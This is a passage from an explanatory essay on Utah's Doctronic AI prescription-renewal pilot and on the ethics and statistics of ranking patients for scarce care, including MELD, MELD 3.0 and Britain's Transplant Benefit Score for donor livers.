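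In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. News reports gave two figures for how often physicians agreed with the system, 91 and 97 per cent. Both come from the state's data sheet and are shares of the requests that the system recommended for renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician to review these requests agreed in 91 per cent of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 per cent. A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the 97 per cent counts every renewal that either physician found appropriate.

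The agreement rate is 91 per cent. Seeking a second opinion only on disputed cases can raise this rate but not lower it, because no second physician reviews the renewals that the first one approved.

Out of every 100 requests, the results come to roughly this:

| What the system did | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | First physician agreed | 66 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second did not | 4 |
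| | Neither physician approved on the information available | 2 |
| Escalated to a physician (28) | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| | Escalation was overcautious | 9 |

Across all requests, then, the first physician agreed with the system about 85 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreement was over excessive caution. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires at least 95 per cent agreement before physicians may stop approving each prescription in advance in the newer pilots where an AI system starts a treatment, such as the one for acne. Doctronic would meet that threshold on the 97 per cent figure, but not on the 91 per cent one.

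Neither figure measures safety directly. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and used the information the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the system failed to ask about a fall or a bleeding ulcer, a reviewer reading its notes might have no reason to suspect one. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small.

An earlier update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the possible harm in each disagreement and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it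 had left most of those measurements to later phases.

### The medical board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

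The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This answered the board's concern only for the first phase, because the purpose of the pilot was to find out whether the physician's approval could be removed.

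Two weeks later, the state conceded part of the board's case in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memorandum acknowledges that the Surescripts network shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but lacks the blood tests, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes in a full health record. It also acknowledges that such records matter most for long-term illness, the pilot's main focus. For example, a patient's kidney function may have declined since the last prescription without the patient knowing.

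The office nonetheless decided not to require access to full records, because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and the requirement would shut some of them out. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who declined both why. Another of its arguments, that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weak because the same memorandum proposes compulsory blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and kidney checks for people taking apixaban.

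Its proposals for individual drugs are stricter. Before each renewal of apixaban, the system would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. A yes to any of these questions would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, from the list.

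The legal scholar Michelle Mello criticised Utah's pilot for having no plan for independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has now commissioned an independent review of Doctronic's data and set up a working group with the board. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ends in October 2026, and the office must decide whether to extend it.

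### How many safe cases are enough?

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The limit of about 3/n that applied to the AMIE conversations also applies here, and a short calculation shows where it comes from.

Let p be the true rate of serious errors and n the number of cases. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

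(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (one drug group in the first phase) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (the original first and second phases together) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

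A first phase with no serious errors would therefore be compatible with a rate of 12,000 serious errors per million renewals. That rate might be tolerable for a drug group in which the worst error is a wasted bottle of vitamins, but not for blood thinners. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error, or about 47,000 if there is one. Physicians review at most 10 per cent of renewals in the third phase, so the system would have issued at least 300,000 by the time they had reviewed 30,000.

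The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, the limit after 250 cases with no serious error found doubles to 2.4 per cent. The calculation further assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so it becomes less reliable if the software or the patients change.

Utah can make changes before it reaches 30,000 cases, because reviewing cases afterward still produces evidence and the state can move low-risk drugs forward first. But the number of cases for each drug group should depend on how bad its worst plausible error is, instead of being 250 for every group.

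### Would patients be better off without the doctor?

Doctronic bases its case for removing the physician partly on accuracy. Its proposal to Utah cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. But urgent care involves different decisions from the long-term management of high blood pressure, and agreement with clinicians cannot show that a system is better than they are.

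Even if the system is more accurate than a doctor, a doctor's check might still improve its decisions. Utah is choosing between the system alone and the system with a physician checking it, so the evidence needs to show how much the check adds. It could add very little. In the NOHARM tests on written cases, physicians working with a language model scored below the best models working alone. The clearest sign that the check adds something in Utah is that neither physician would approve roughly 3 per cent of the recommended renewals without more information. Approving every case in advance is a poor use of a physician's time if that information rarely changes the decision, but if it sometimes reveals failing kidneys in a patient on a blood thinner, the check is worth keeping for that drug. The published percentages do not show what the missing information would have revealed, but Doctronic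 and the state could find out by following up the disputed cases.

Access to care is the stronger argument for these systems. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40 per cent of today's care providers to retire by 2035. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and skips doses during a three-week wait for an appointment, which raises the risk of a stroke. Without the AI system, this patient would go untreated during the wait, so even a system somewhat worse than a good doctor could leave the patient better off.

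Supporters tend to overstate the benefit of faster renewals. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, but people also stop taking them because of side effects or because they feel well. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting the prescription causes about 30 per cent of the problem. His figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and a faster renewal would not help them.

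Patients without a regular doctor also have other options. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Doctronic sells video appointments with a physician for $39. The AI system should be compared with these services, and the state has not yet published evidence that the system keeps more people on their medicines than they do. The access argument is also weaker for patients who have a doctor. Mello warns that they could miss out on the cancer screenings or vaccinations that a renewal appointment can lead to.

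Other critics say that treatment decisions need human qualities. Part of this objection is a factual one about whether an AI system would get the information it needs. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient may mention a headache or a rash at a prescription renewal, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is the cause. The medical board's chair, Alan Smith, made a related point in minutes published by the State of Utah, saying that patients leave things out and an AI system can only work with what it receives. A well-designed system can ask about rashes, perhaps more reliably than a tired doctor. But it cannot notice a rash that the patient never mentions, or see that she is confused and short of breath, unless someone gives it the means.

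Empathy and moral judgement are different. A kind manner helps frightened patients, and people may value it for its own sake, but few patients need comfort when they renew a prescription for cholesterol pills. Moral judgement matters when the medical facts leave a choice between things that the patient values. An implanted defibrillator needs no compassion to restart a patient's heart, because she and her doctor have already agreed that it should. But if she later develops terminal cancer, the device may shock her repeatedly as she dies. It still measures her heartbeat correctly, but the rule it follows is now wrong for her. Someone has to raise the subject, find out what she wants and switch the shocks off.

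The objection therefore applies to only some decisions. Renewing a tolerated drug for a stable patient mostly carries out a choice that she and her doctor made earlier. But if she is old and frail and wonders whether the drug is still worth taking, the choice is open again, and she should be able to discuss it with someone who can change the plan. Utah's system cannot change the plan, so it must refer such cases to someone who can.

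Defenders of AI reply that doctors are less careful and attentive than critics describe. The state argues this in detail in its memorandum. Many clinics process prescription renewals in a queue, where a covering doctor who may never have met the patient approves them with little individual review. Emergency departments and telehealth services often prescribe without the patient's full record. Defenders therefore consider it unreasonable to forbid an AI system for failing a standard that ordinary care does not meet.

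The memorandum admits one limit to this reply. An emergency doctor who lacks the record can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, but the AI system can only ask questions and check the Surescripts data. Another limit is that a flaw in one AI system can affect every patient with the same combination of drugs, whereas a careless doctor harms only some of her own patients. However, software logs its decisions, and engineers who find the flaw can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with the habits of thousands of doctors.

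The fact that doctors make mistakes does not show that they make more of them than the system does. The memorandum concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so it is unclear what human error rate the AI system is supposed to beat. Utah could measure that rate by giving independent reviewers a mix of renewals from the system and from ordinary clinics, with the patients' full records, without telling them which were which.

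## Rules for deciding who is treated first

Unlike renewing a prescription, giving one patient an intensive-care bed or a donor liver leaves one fewer for other patients, so ranking patients for these requires a moral rule as well as predictions. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation."

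### Three patients and one bed

Suppose three patients need the only free bed in an intensive-care unit. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Age | Survival without the bed | Survival with it | Years ahead if she survives | Gain in survival | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 50% | 80% | 50 | 30 points | 15 |
| B | 60 | 10% | 60% | 20 | 50 points | 10 |
| C | 75 | 5% | 30% | 8 | 25 points | 2 |

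If the sickest patient comes first, C gets the bed, because she has a 95 per cent chance of dying without it. If the aim is to save the most lives, B gets it. Treating 100 patients like B would save 50 lives, compared with 30 for patients like A and 25 for patients like C. A gets it if the aim is to save the most life-years (the gain in the chance of survival multiplied by the years ahead), or if the youngest comes first. A lottery gives each patient one chance in three, and a queue gives the bed to whoever arrived first.

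Better data could change the choice under some of these rules. If A had only 30 years ahead of her, she would gain nine life-years and B would be treated first instead. But no data could show whether to count lives or life-years.

### The case for and against each rule

A lottery treats the three patients as equals and is hard to rig. But it ignores differences most people would think important, such as whether a patient stands to gain 40 years of life or four months. Persad and colleagues would use it mainly to choose between patients with roughly equal claims to treatment.

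Treating patients in order of waiting time spares doctors from taking a patient off a ventilator when someone with a stronger claim arrives. It can also seem as random as a lottery, but people with money and information tend to join the queue sooner, and some well-off Americans have put themselves on several transplant lists at once.

Treating the sickest first appeals to the urge to rescue someone who is about to die. Persad and colleagues reject this rule, partly because very sick patients often benefit less from treatment. They also argue that when a shortage is permanent, as with donor organs, a healthier patient passed over today may be just as sick next year, when there will still be no spare organ. This argument is stronger for livers than for intensive-care beds, since a patient who can safely wait two days may get the next bed.

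Giving priority to the youngest favours those who have had the least life. Persad and colleagues argue that this differs from favouring one sex or race, because everyone passes through each age. But a strict youngest-first rule would put infants ahead of young adults, and they consider the death of a 20-year-old worse than that of a two-month-old. Their proposal, the "complete lives system", gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, and considers prognosis and the number of lives saved. They call it a framework rather than an algorithm. It has no numerical weights, so a programmer would have to make further moral choices to turn it into a priority score.

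The philosopher John Harris opposes ranking people by the years they have left. *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?* restates his earlier principle that everyone who wants to go on living has the rest of her life to lose, and values it equally, whether she is 17 or 70. On this view, C's eight years matter as much as A's 50. Harris also points out that nobody knows how long she will live. This is a good reason not to rank patients on small differences in predicted lifespan, but it is less convincing when one patient would gain decades and another a few weeks.

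Later work has not settled the dispute. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a 2020 framework by Emanuel and others whose four values include maximising benefits, and points out that users must still decide whether this means saving the most lives or the most life-years. That is the choice between B and A. *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, by Cookson and Dolan, reports that members of the public who discussed four hypothetical patients in small groups seemed to support a mixture of need, total benefit and equality. Anyone who wants a mixture has to decide how much each part counts.

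### How a score contains a rule

A priority score can combine two aims by giving each a weight. For the three patients, it might be

score = w × (risk of death without the bed) + (1 − w) × (chance of survival with it),

where w is the weight on urgency. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, give the example of 70 per cent for urgency and 30 per cent for survival. With those weights, B comes first with 81 points, ahead of C with 75.5 and A with 59. If urgency counts for 90 per cent, C narrowly beats B. If it counts for 30 per cent, A does. Whoever sets w therefore chooses the patient.

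The American MELD score, short for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, puts all the weight on urgency. The national transplant network has used it since 2002 to rank people waiting for a liver, and it now applies to candidates aged 12 and over. It predicts death within three months without a transplant. The original formula was

MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43,

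where ln is the natural logarithm. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Patients receive a score between 6 and 40, and those with higher scores generally get earlier offers. Nothing in the formula estimates how long a patient would live with a new liver. The designers built in the sickest-first rule when they chose the target. Britain's Transplant Benefit Score has a different target, the survival that a transplant adds.

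A more accurate score is not necessarily fairer. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, found that candidates aged 65 or over had about 3.5 times the risk of death within 180 days of candidates aged 18 to 35. MELD leaves age out, which they call unethical because it understates the danger to older patients. Adding age would improve the prediction and move older patients up the list, but someone who thinks the young have a stronger claim would want older patients moved down.

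### MELD 3.0 and the disadvantage to women

Muscles produce creatinine, and women have less muscle than men on average. A woman's creatinine can therefore be lower than a man's even when her kidneys are just as damaged. If hers is 1.5 milligrams per decilitre and his is 2.0, the original MELD formula gives her about 2.8 fewer points. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, women's transplant rate was 9 per cent below men's before MELD and 14 per cent below afterwards.

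The network introduced a revised score, MELD 3.0, in July 2023. It gives women 1.33 extra points, adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and lowers the cap on creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0. Under the sickest-first rule, the extra points are a correction, meant to make the same score represent the same risk in both sexes. Overall accuracy barely changed. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* gives a concordance of 0.869, up from 0.862. Concordance is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who dies sooner has the higher score. The revision can still matter a great deal to the patients whose rank it changes.

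Three analyses compared outcomes before and after the change. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises a study by several transplant centres. Healio (2024) reports results from Allison Kwong, who helped develop the new score. Di Napoli and colleagues studied survival over 180 days.

| Outcome | Before: women / men | After: women / men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% / 51.7% | 50.6% / 53.8% | 5.7 → 3.2 |
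| Survival at 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% / 93.6% | 92.1% / 93.2% | 2.1 → 1.1 |
| Survival on the list at 90 days (Healio) | 86.5% / 90.2% | 90.9% / 92.6% | 3.7 → 1.7 |
| Survival at 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% / 93.9% | 92.3% / 92.8% | 1.0 → 0.5 |

The gap shrank by roughly half in each comparison. Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed because women still fared worse and survival fell for both sexes, but their figures fit a partial success better. They also describe their two comparison periods as equally long, although the earlier one is about three months shorter according to the dates they give.

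These comparisons cannot show that the new score caused the improvement, because other things changed at the same time. Hep notes that better technology had increased the supply of livers, which helped men too. The transplant network's first-year review, *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025), found that women's transplant rate had risen slightly above men's. It found no statistically significant change in how often candidates left the list because they had died or become too sick for surgery.

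The improvement may not have lasted. In *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025) followed 60,159 candidates up to September 2024. Women's chances of a transplant rose faster than men's at first, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of the study. In data for the whole period, adjusting for height removed the difference between the sexes.

The likely reason is that many donor livers are too large for small patients. Nancy Reau, a liver specialist quoted in HCPLive's *Liver Transplant Access in the MELD 3.0 Era* (2026), says surgeons often decline offers because of a size mismatch, and that very small men face the same barrier. The 1.33 points are based on sex rather than height, and a higher rank does not solve the size mismatch. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that one or two more points for the shortest 8 per cent of women would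 be enough to reduce deaths on the waiting list. But a small patient's score is not wrong just because she waits longer than others with the same risk of death. Moving her up would mean giving weight to equal access as well as urgency, which changes the moral rule.

### Arguments over ranking by algorithm

Speed is one reason to let software rank patients. A donated liver deteriorates within hours, so no committee could compare every candidate each time one becomes available. A fixed formula also ranks patients by the same criteria at every hospital.

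The best argument for a formula is that people can see what it counts, which makes it much easier to check and correct than private judgement. In the 1960s, when dialysis was very scarce, committees in Seattle chose who would receive it partly by judging patients' social worth, and they favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues also describe doctors who quietly kept old or very ill people off waiting lists that were supposed to be first come, first served. Researchers could find MELD's disadvantage to women because every candidate had a score, and the network could correct it by changing the formula.

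The main objection to a formula is that it favours whatever is easy to measure. MELD replaced a system that also counted fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. There was good reason to drop these signs, because doctors assessed them differently and could exaggerate them, but they still help show how ill a patient is. Laboratory values don't prevent all manipulation either. Persad and colleagues report that some transplant centres altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to get them organs.

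A formula can also miss unusual cases. The American system therefore makes exceptions, giving extra priority to patients whose blood tests understate their need, such as some with liver cancer. But exceptions bring back human judgement and some of its problems. Women receive fewer exception points than men, partly because liver cancer is more common in men, so the network has to check both the exceptions and the formula for unfairness.

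Developers might try to avoid choosing weights by training a model on transplant committees' past decisions. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues see some advantages in this, including speed and the chance to even out the biases of individual committees. But the model would also copy any bias the committees shared. A model trained on Seattle's decisions would probably have learned to favour churchgoers. The developers would still have made a moral choice by treating the old decisions as worth copying, and officials who later wanted to help a neglected group would have to add a rule. A similar problem arises when someone asks a large language model to choose between kidney patients, because nobody has openly decided how much each factor should count.

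### Public attitudes in Britain

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked people in Britain what they thought of using AI to allocate donor livers. They recruited 200 adults through an online survey site and excluded 28 who failed attention checks, leaving 172. Participants read short explanations and scenarios, and gave most answers on seven-point scales.

| View | Share of participants |
|---|---|
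| AI in medicine generally is acceptable | 84.3% |
| AI in liver allocation is acceptable | 69.2% |
| AI would be more consistent than humans | 89% |
| AI would be less biased than humans | 82.0% |
| AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of a case | 73.3% |
| AI would dehumanise healthcare | 61.6% |
| A transplant committee should be able to override the AI | 87.2% |

Participants also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. They gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Of the participants, 40.7 per cent wanted the system to learn from past human decisions, 34.9 per cent wanted people to program its objectives, and the rest were neutral.

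In another part of the survey, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that either an AI or a committee would decide, then asked which of 13 factors should affect priority. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Most people wanted urgency, chance of survival, life-years gained, age and alcohol use to count, and most thought gender, social disadvantage and criminal record were irrelevant.

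This support is weaker than it looks, because the 69.2 per cent includes people who found AI only "slightly acceptable" and the question did not offer a human decision-maker as an alternative. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have made the answers more favourable, since other studies find that people generally prefer humans to make medical and ethical decisions. The survey was also a small pilot that recorded first impressions. Most worryingly, 10.5 per cent said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated livers. If even some of them followed through, the loss of donors could outweigh the benefit of a better ranking.

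### What makes a rule legitimate

Patients can accept a rule as legitimate even if they would have chosen another. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed conditions for legitimacy that are still widely used. Decision-makers must publish the rule, along with reasons that people looking for fair terms would accept as relevant. There must be a way to appeal and to revise the rule, and someone must enforce these conditions. Persad and colleagues similarly ask for rules that the public can understand, discuss and change, but warn that a fair procedure does not guarantee a just result.

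Publicly explaining a decision matters more when ranking patients than when treating one. Primc (2026) argues in *Beyond generic principles* that a patient may reasonably consent to an opaque but accurate model that helps her decide whether to accept an organ, but that allocating organs requires a model people can explain, even if it is somewhat less accurate. A ranking also affects the other patients competing for the organ, and one patient's consent doesn't cover them.

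Public participation helped shape the American rules for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s, waiting time largely determined who received a kidney. The transplant network began a review that lasted about ten years. In 2007 it held a public forum on a score based on the life-years each patient would gain from a transplant. Critics objected that this would take too many kidneys away from older people. A 2011 proposal would have matched most kidneys to recipients close to the donor's age, but the network dropped the idea after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination. It published another version for comment in 2012, and the final rules took effect in December 2014.

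These rules are a compromise. The best 20 per cent of kidneys go first to the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival after a transplant. Waiting time still counts for most other candidates, and patients who are hard to match get extra priority. The network also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list later. This partly answers the objection that queues favour people who know how to join them early.

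The process took ten years, which is a long time to keep a rule that many people thought needed replacing, and transplant professionals can follow a debate of that length more easily than patients on dialysis can. Age also remained in the formula for expected survival, so younger patients kept some of their advantage. But patients and officials could object before the rules took effect, and the network has revised them since. In 2023, it required hospitals to check whether a kidney-function formula that adjusted for race had delayed the start of Black patients' waiting time, and to correct the dates.

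An intensive-care unit cannot consult the public while patients wait for a bed. The hospital needs to agree on and publish its rule beforehand, and afterwards review which patients it turned away under that rule.

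## The British score that allocates donor livers

Britain's rule for donor livers met several of these conditions. Patient groups commented on it before it took effect, its criteria are public, and a committee monitors the results. But it gave older adults a large advantage over younger ones, which was not one of its stated aims. Much of the advantage came from a technical choice to count only five years of survival.

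NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in Britain, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Until then, most livers went first to the transplant centre for the donor's area, which gave them to its own patients, mainly according to need. The new scheme ranks patients nationwide by a priority score called the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list as expected results.

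### From donor to offer

The score ranks candidates only for livers from donors who have died by brain-death criteria. If the donor died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to the local transplant centre, which chooses the patient itself.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the order in which patients are offered an adult donor's liver. Patients with sudden liver failure, who may die within days, come first. Several smaller groups follow, including children with a rare liver cancer and patients who need another organ as well. If none of them takes the liver, a computer makes a random draw. There is a 90 per cent chance that it offers the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or the most common liver cancer, who are ranked by TBS. Otherwise, it offers the liver to patients with "variant syndromes", who are ranked by waiting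 time. These are conditions in which the usual measures of liver failure understate the need for a transplant.

Only patients who weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor enter the TBS ranking. The computer calculates each score to five decimal places and breaks ties by registration number. The top patient's transplant centre then has 45 minutes to respond, and it can accept the liver only for that patient. The offer is a recommendation because a surgeon can refuse it, but the computer's decision to pass over lower-ranked patients is autonomous because a surgeon cannot claim the liver for one of them instead.

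NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the liver list in its annual report (2025). In the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers through named offers ranked by the score, a little over a third of all liver transplants from deceased donors (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*). Many other livers went to patients higher in the offering order or to centres that chose the recipients themselves.

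### What the score calculates

The current policy lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, kidney function, several blood tests and, for those with cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported 28 inputs in 2023, so the list has become shorter.

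These inputs go into two statistical models, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. Each model starts from a baseline B(t), the chance that a reference patient is still alive after time t, and adjusts it for the patient:

S(t) = B(t)ʳ, where r = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Each x is a characteristic, such as bilirubin level, and each β is the weight that statisticians estimated for it from past patients. A patient with r = 2 has twice the reference patient's risk of dying at any moment. If the reference patient has an 80 per cent chance of living for a year, the patient with r = 2 has a chance of 0.8², or 64 per cent.

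The score is the area under the predicted survival curve with a transplant, minus the area under the curve without one, both measured over five years:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt.

S₁ is the survival curve with this donor's liver and S₀ the curve without a transplant. The area under each curve is the average time a patient with those chances would live within the period. Suppose a patient's chance of being alive with the transplant averages 93, 91, 89, 87 and 85 per cent in five successive years. These add up to 4.45 years. Without the transplant, her chances might average 60, 30, 15, 8 and 4 per cent, which add up to 1.17 years. Her score is the difference, 3.28 years, or about 1,200 days.

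### How the five-year limit reverses the order

The formula does not count survival beyond the fifth year. Two invented patients illustrate the effect, using fixed lifespans instead of survival curves to simplify the arithmetic.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with a transplant | 25 | 12 |
| Years of life without one | 3 | 1 |
| Total gain | 22 | 11 |
| Gain counted up to five years | 2 | 4 |

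The older patient ranks first, even though the younger one would gain twice as many years from a transplant. The score counts at most five years of survival after a transplant, and both patients would live longer than that, so each is credited with five years. Their ranking then depends only on how long they would survive without a transplant, and the older patient would die sooner.

Raising the limit to ten years would not change the order, because the younger patient would gain seven years and the older one nine. The younger patient would come first only if the limit exceeded 14 years.

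Real patients show the same pattern. Researchers applied the score to 1,808 people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, combining their records with representative synthetic data. All had livers damaged enough to qualify for the waiting list. The medians, in days, were:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
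| Predicted survival without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores differ slightly from the subtraction because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups' predicted survival differs by 26 days with a transplant and by 598 days without one. Almost all of the older patients' advantage therefore comes from the prediction that they would die sooner if they stayed on the list. Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116.

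The two age groups had equally severe liver disease according to three standard scores, including the American MELD and MELD 3.0. But on the British score, some older patients could score high enough to expect a liver offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients had to be extremely ill to reach the same score.

Part of the predicted difference in survival is real. The American data described earlier also showed a much higher risk of death among older candidates. But the British estimate may exaggerate the difference, because patients leave the waiting-list records when they receive a transplant. If doctors used to find livers quickly for the sickest young adults, those who remained on the list would have been healthier on average, and waiting would look safer for the young than it was.

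The change also affected waiting times. BBC News reported that patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap later grew to 156 days. The gap roughly quadrupled, but these figures don't support the headline's claim that young people wait four times longer.

### The warning in 2015

Three years before the scheme began, a patient group pointed out the problem in its response to the official consultation: "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients" (quoted in Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). The group added that a young person who dies loses more years of life, and that a long wait can disrupt a career or the chance to start a family.

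The designers chose five years because their follow-up data covered only that period. This is a common and understandable reason, but it meant that the available records determined how much of a patient's future would count. Narayanan and colleagues point out that even a 2024 paper by the developers, which briefly discusses the five-year limit as a weakness, does not mention its effect on younger patients.

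In its monitoring plan, NHS Blood and Transplant proposed to follow recipients aged 17 to 25 separately to see whether they received transplants in time. That age range excludes the patients aged 26 to 39 whose waits the BBC reported.

The patient group's response makes two complaints. The first is that the score does not measure the benefit of a transplant, as it is meant to. This holds whatever one thinks about age, since a scheme meant to gain life-years should not ignore most of the years that a transplant gives a young adult. The second is that young people have a stronger moral claim to treatment. Someone who rejects that claim, as John Harris would, might accept the ranking that the five-year limit produces. But they would be accepting it as a ranking by risk of death, which the scheme's designers could have adopted openly and with a simpler formula.

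The score also counts only whether patients are alive. The calculation records no loss for a young woman who spends three years on the list in constant pain, as long as she survives. PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease that scars the bile ducts, says in its statement *NLOS* that patients describe their time on the list as "years lost". Doctors typically diagnose this disease in people in their twenties or thirties, so both the limit and the lack of any measure of suffering affect many of these patients.

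### The prediction that cancer prolongs life

The first version of the score had a second fault, which Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in *The Lancet*. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, the model of survival on the waiting list predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means less benefit from one, and so a lower score. For about the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

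Narayanan and colleagues suggest this could have happened because the developers fitted one set of models to patients with cancer and another to everyone else, using different data. The patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other respects. Someone with a small tumour can have a liver that still works well, whereas other patients usually join the list because their livers are failing. Each set of models might describe its own group reasonably well, but a doctor who compares patients across the groups could still get an absurd result.

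The fault resembles the asthma rule in the 1990s pneumonia model, but it was harder to find. Researchers could see the asthma rule by reading the model. In the liver score, the weights in each formula could look sensible, and the error appeared only when someone ran both formulas on the same simulated patients. Publishing the weights helps outsiders check a score, but they also need to be able to test it.

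Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet*. They argued, according to a reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, that young people with cancer have more stable livers, and that early transplants often turn out badly for them because the cancer returns. This may be a good reason to give some cancer patients lower priority, but it does not explain why a patient's predicted survival without a transplant should rise when a cancer diagnosis is added and nothing else changes. The critics answered the letters about their paper in July 2023 (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*).

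The monitoring committee was concerned about the number of offers reaching patients with liver cancer well before the *Lancet* exchange. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020), a paper for the committee that advises on liver transplants, records this concern and notes that the models in use dated from 2014, although the plan was to update them regularly. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, about two years after that paper and more than four years after the scheme began.

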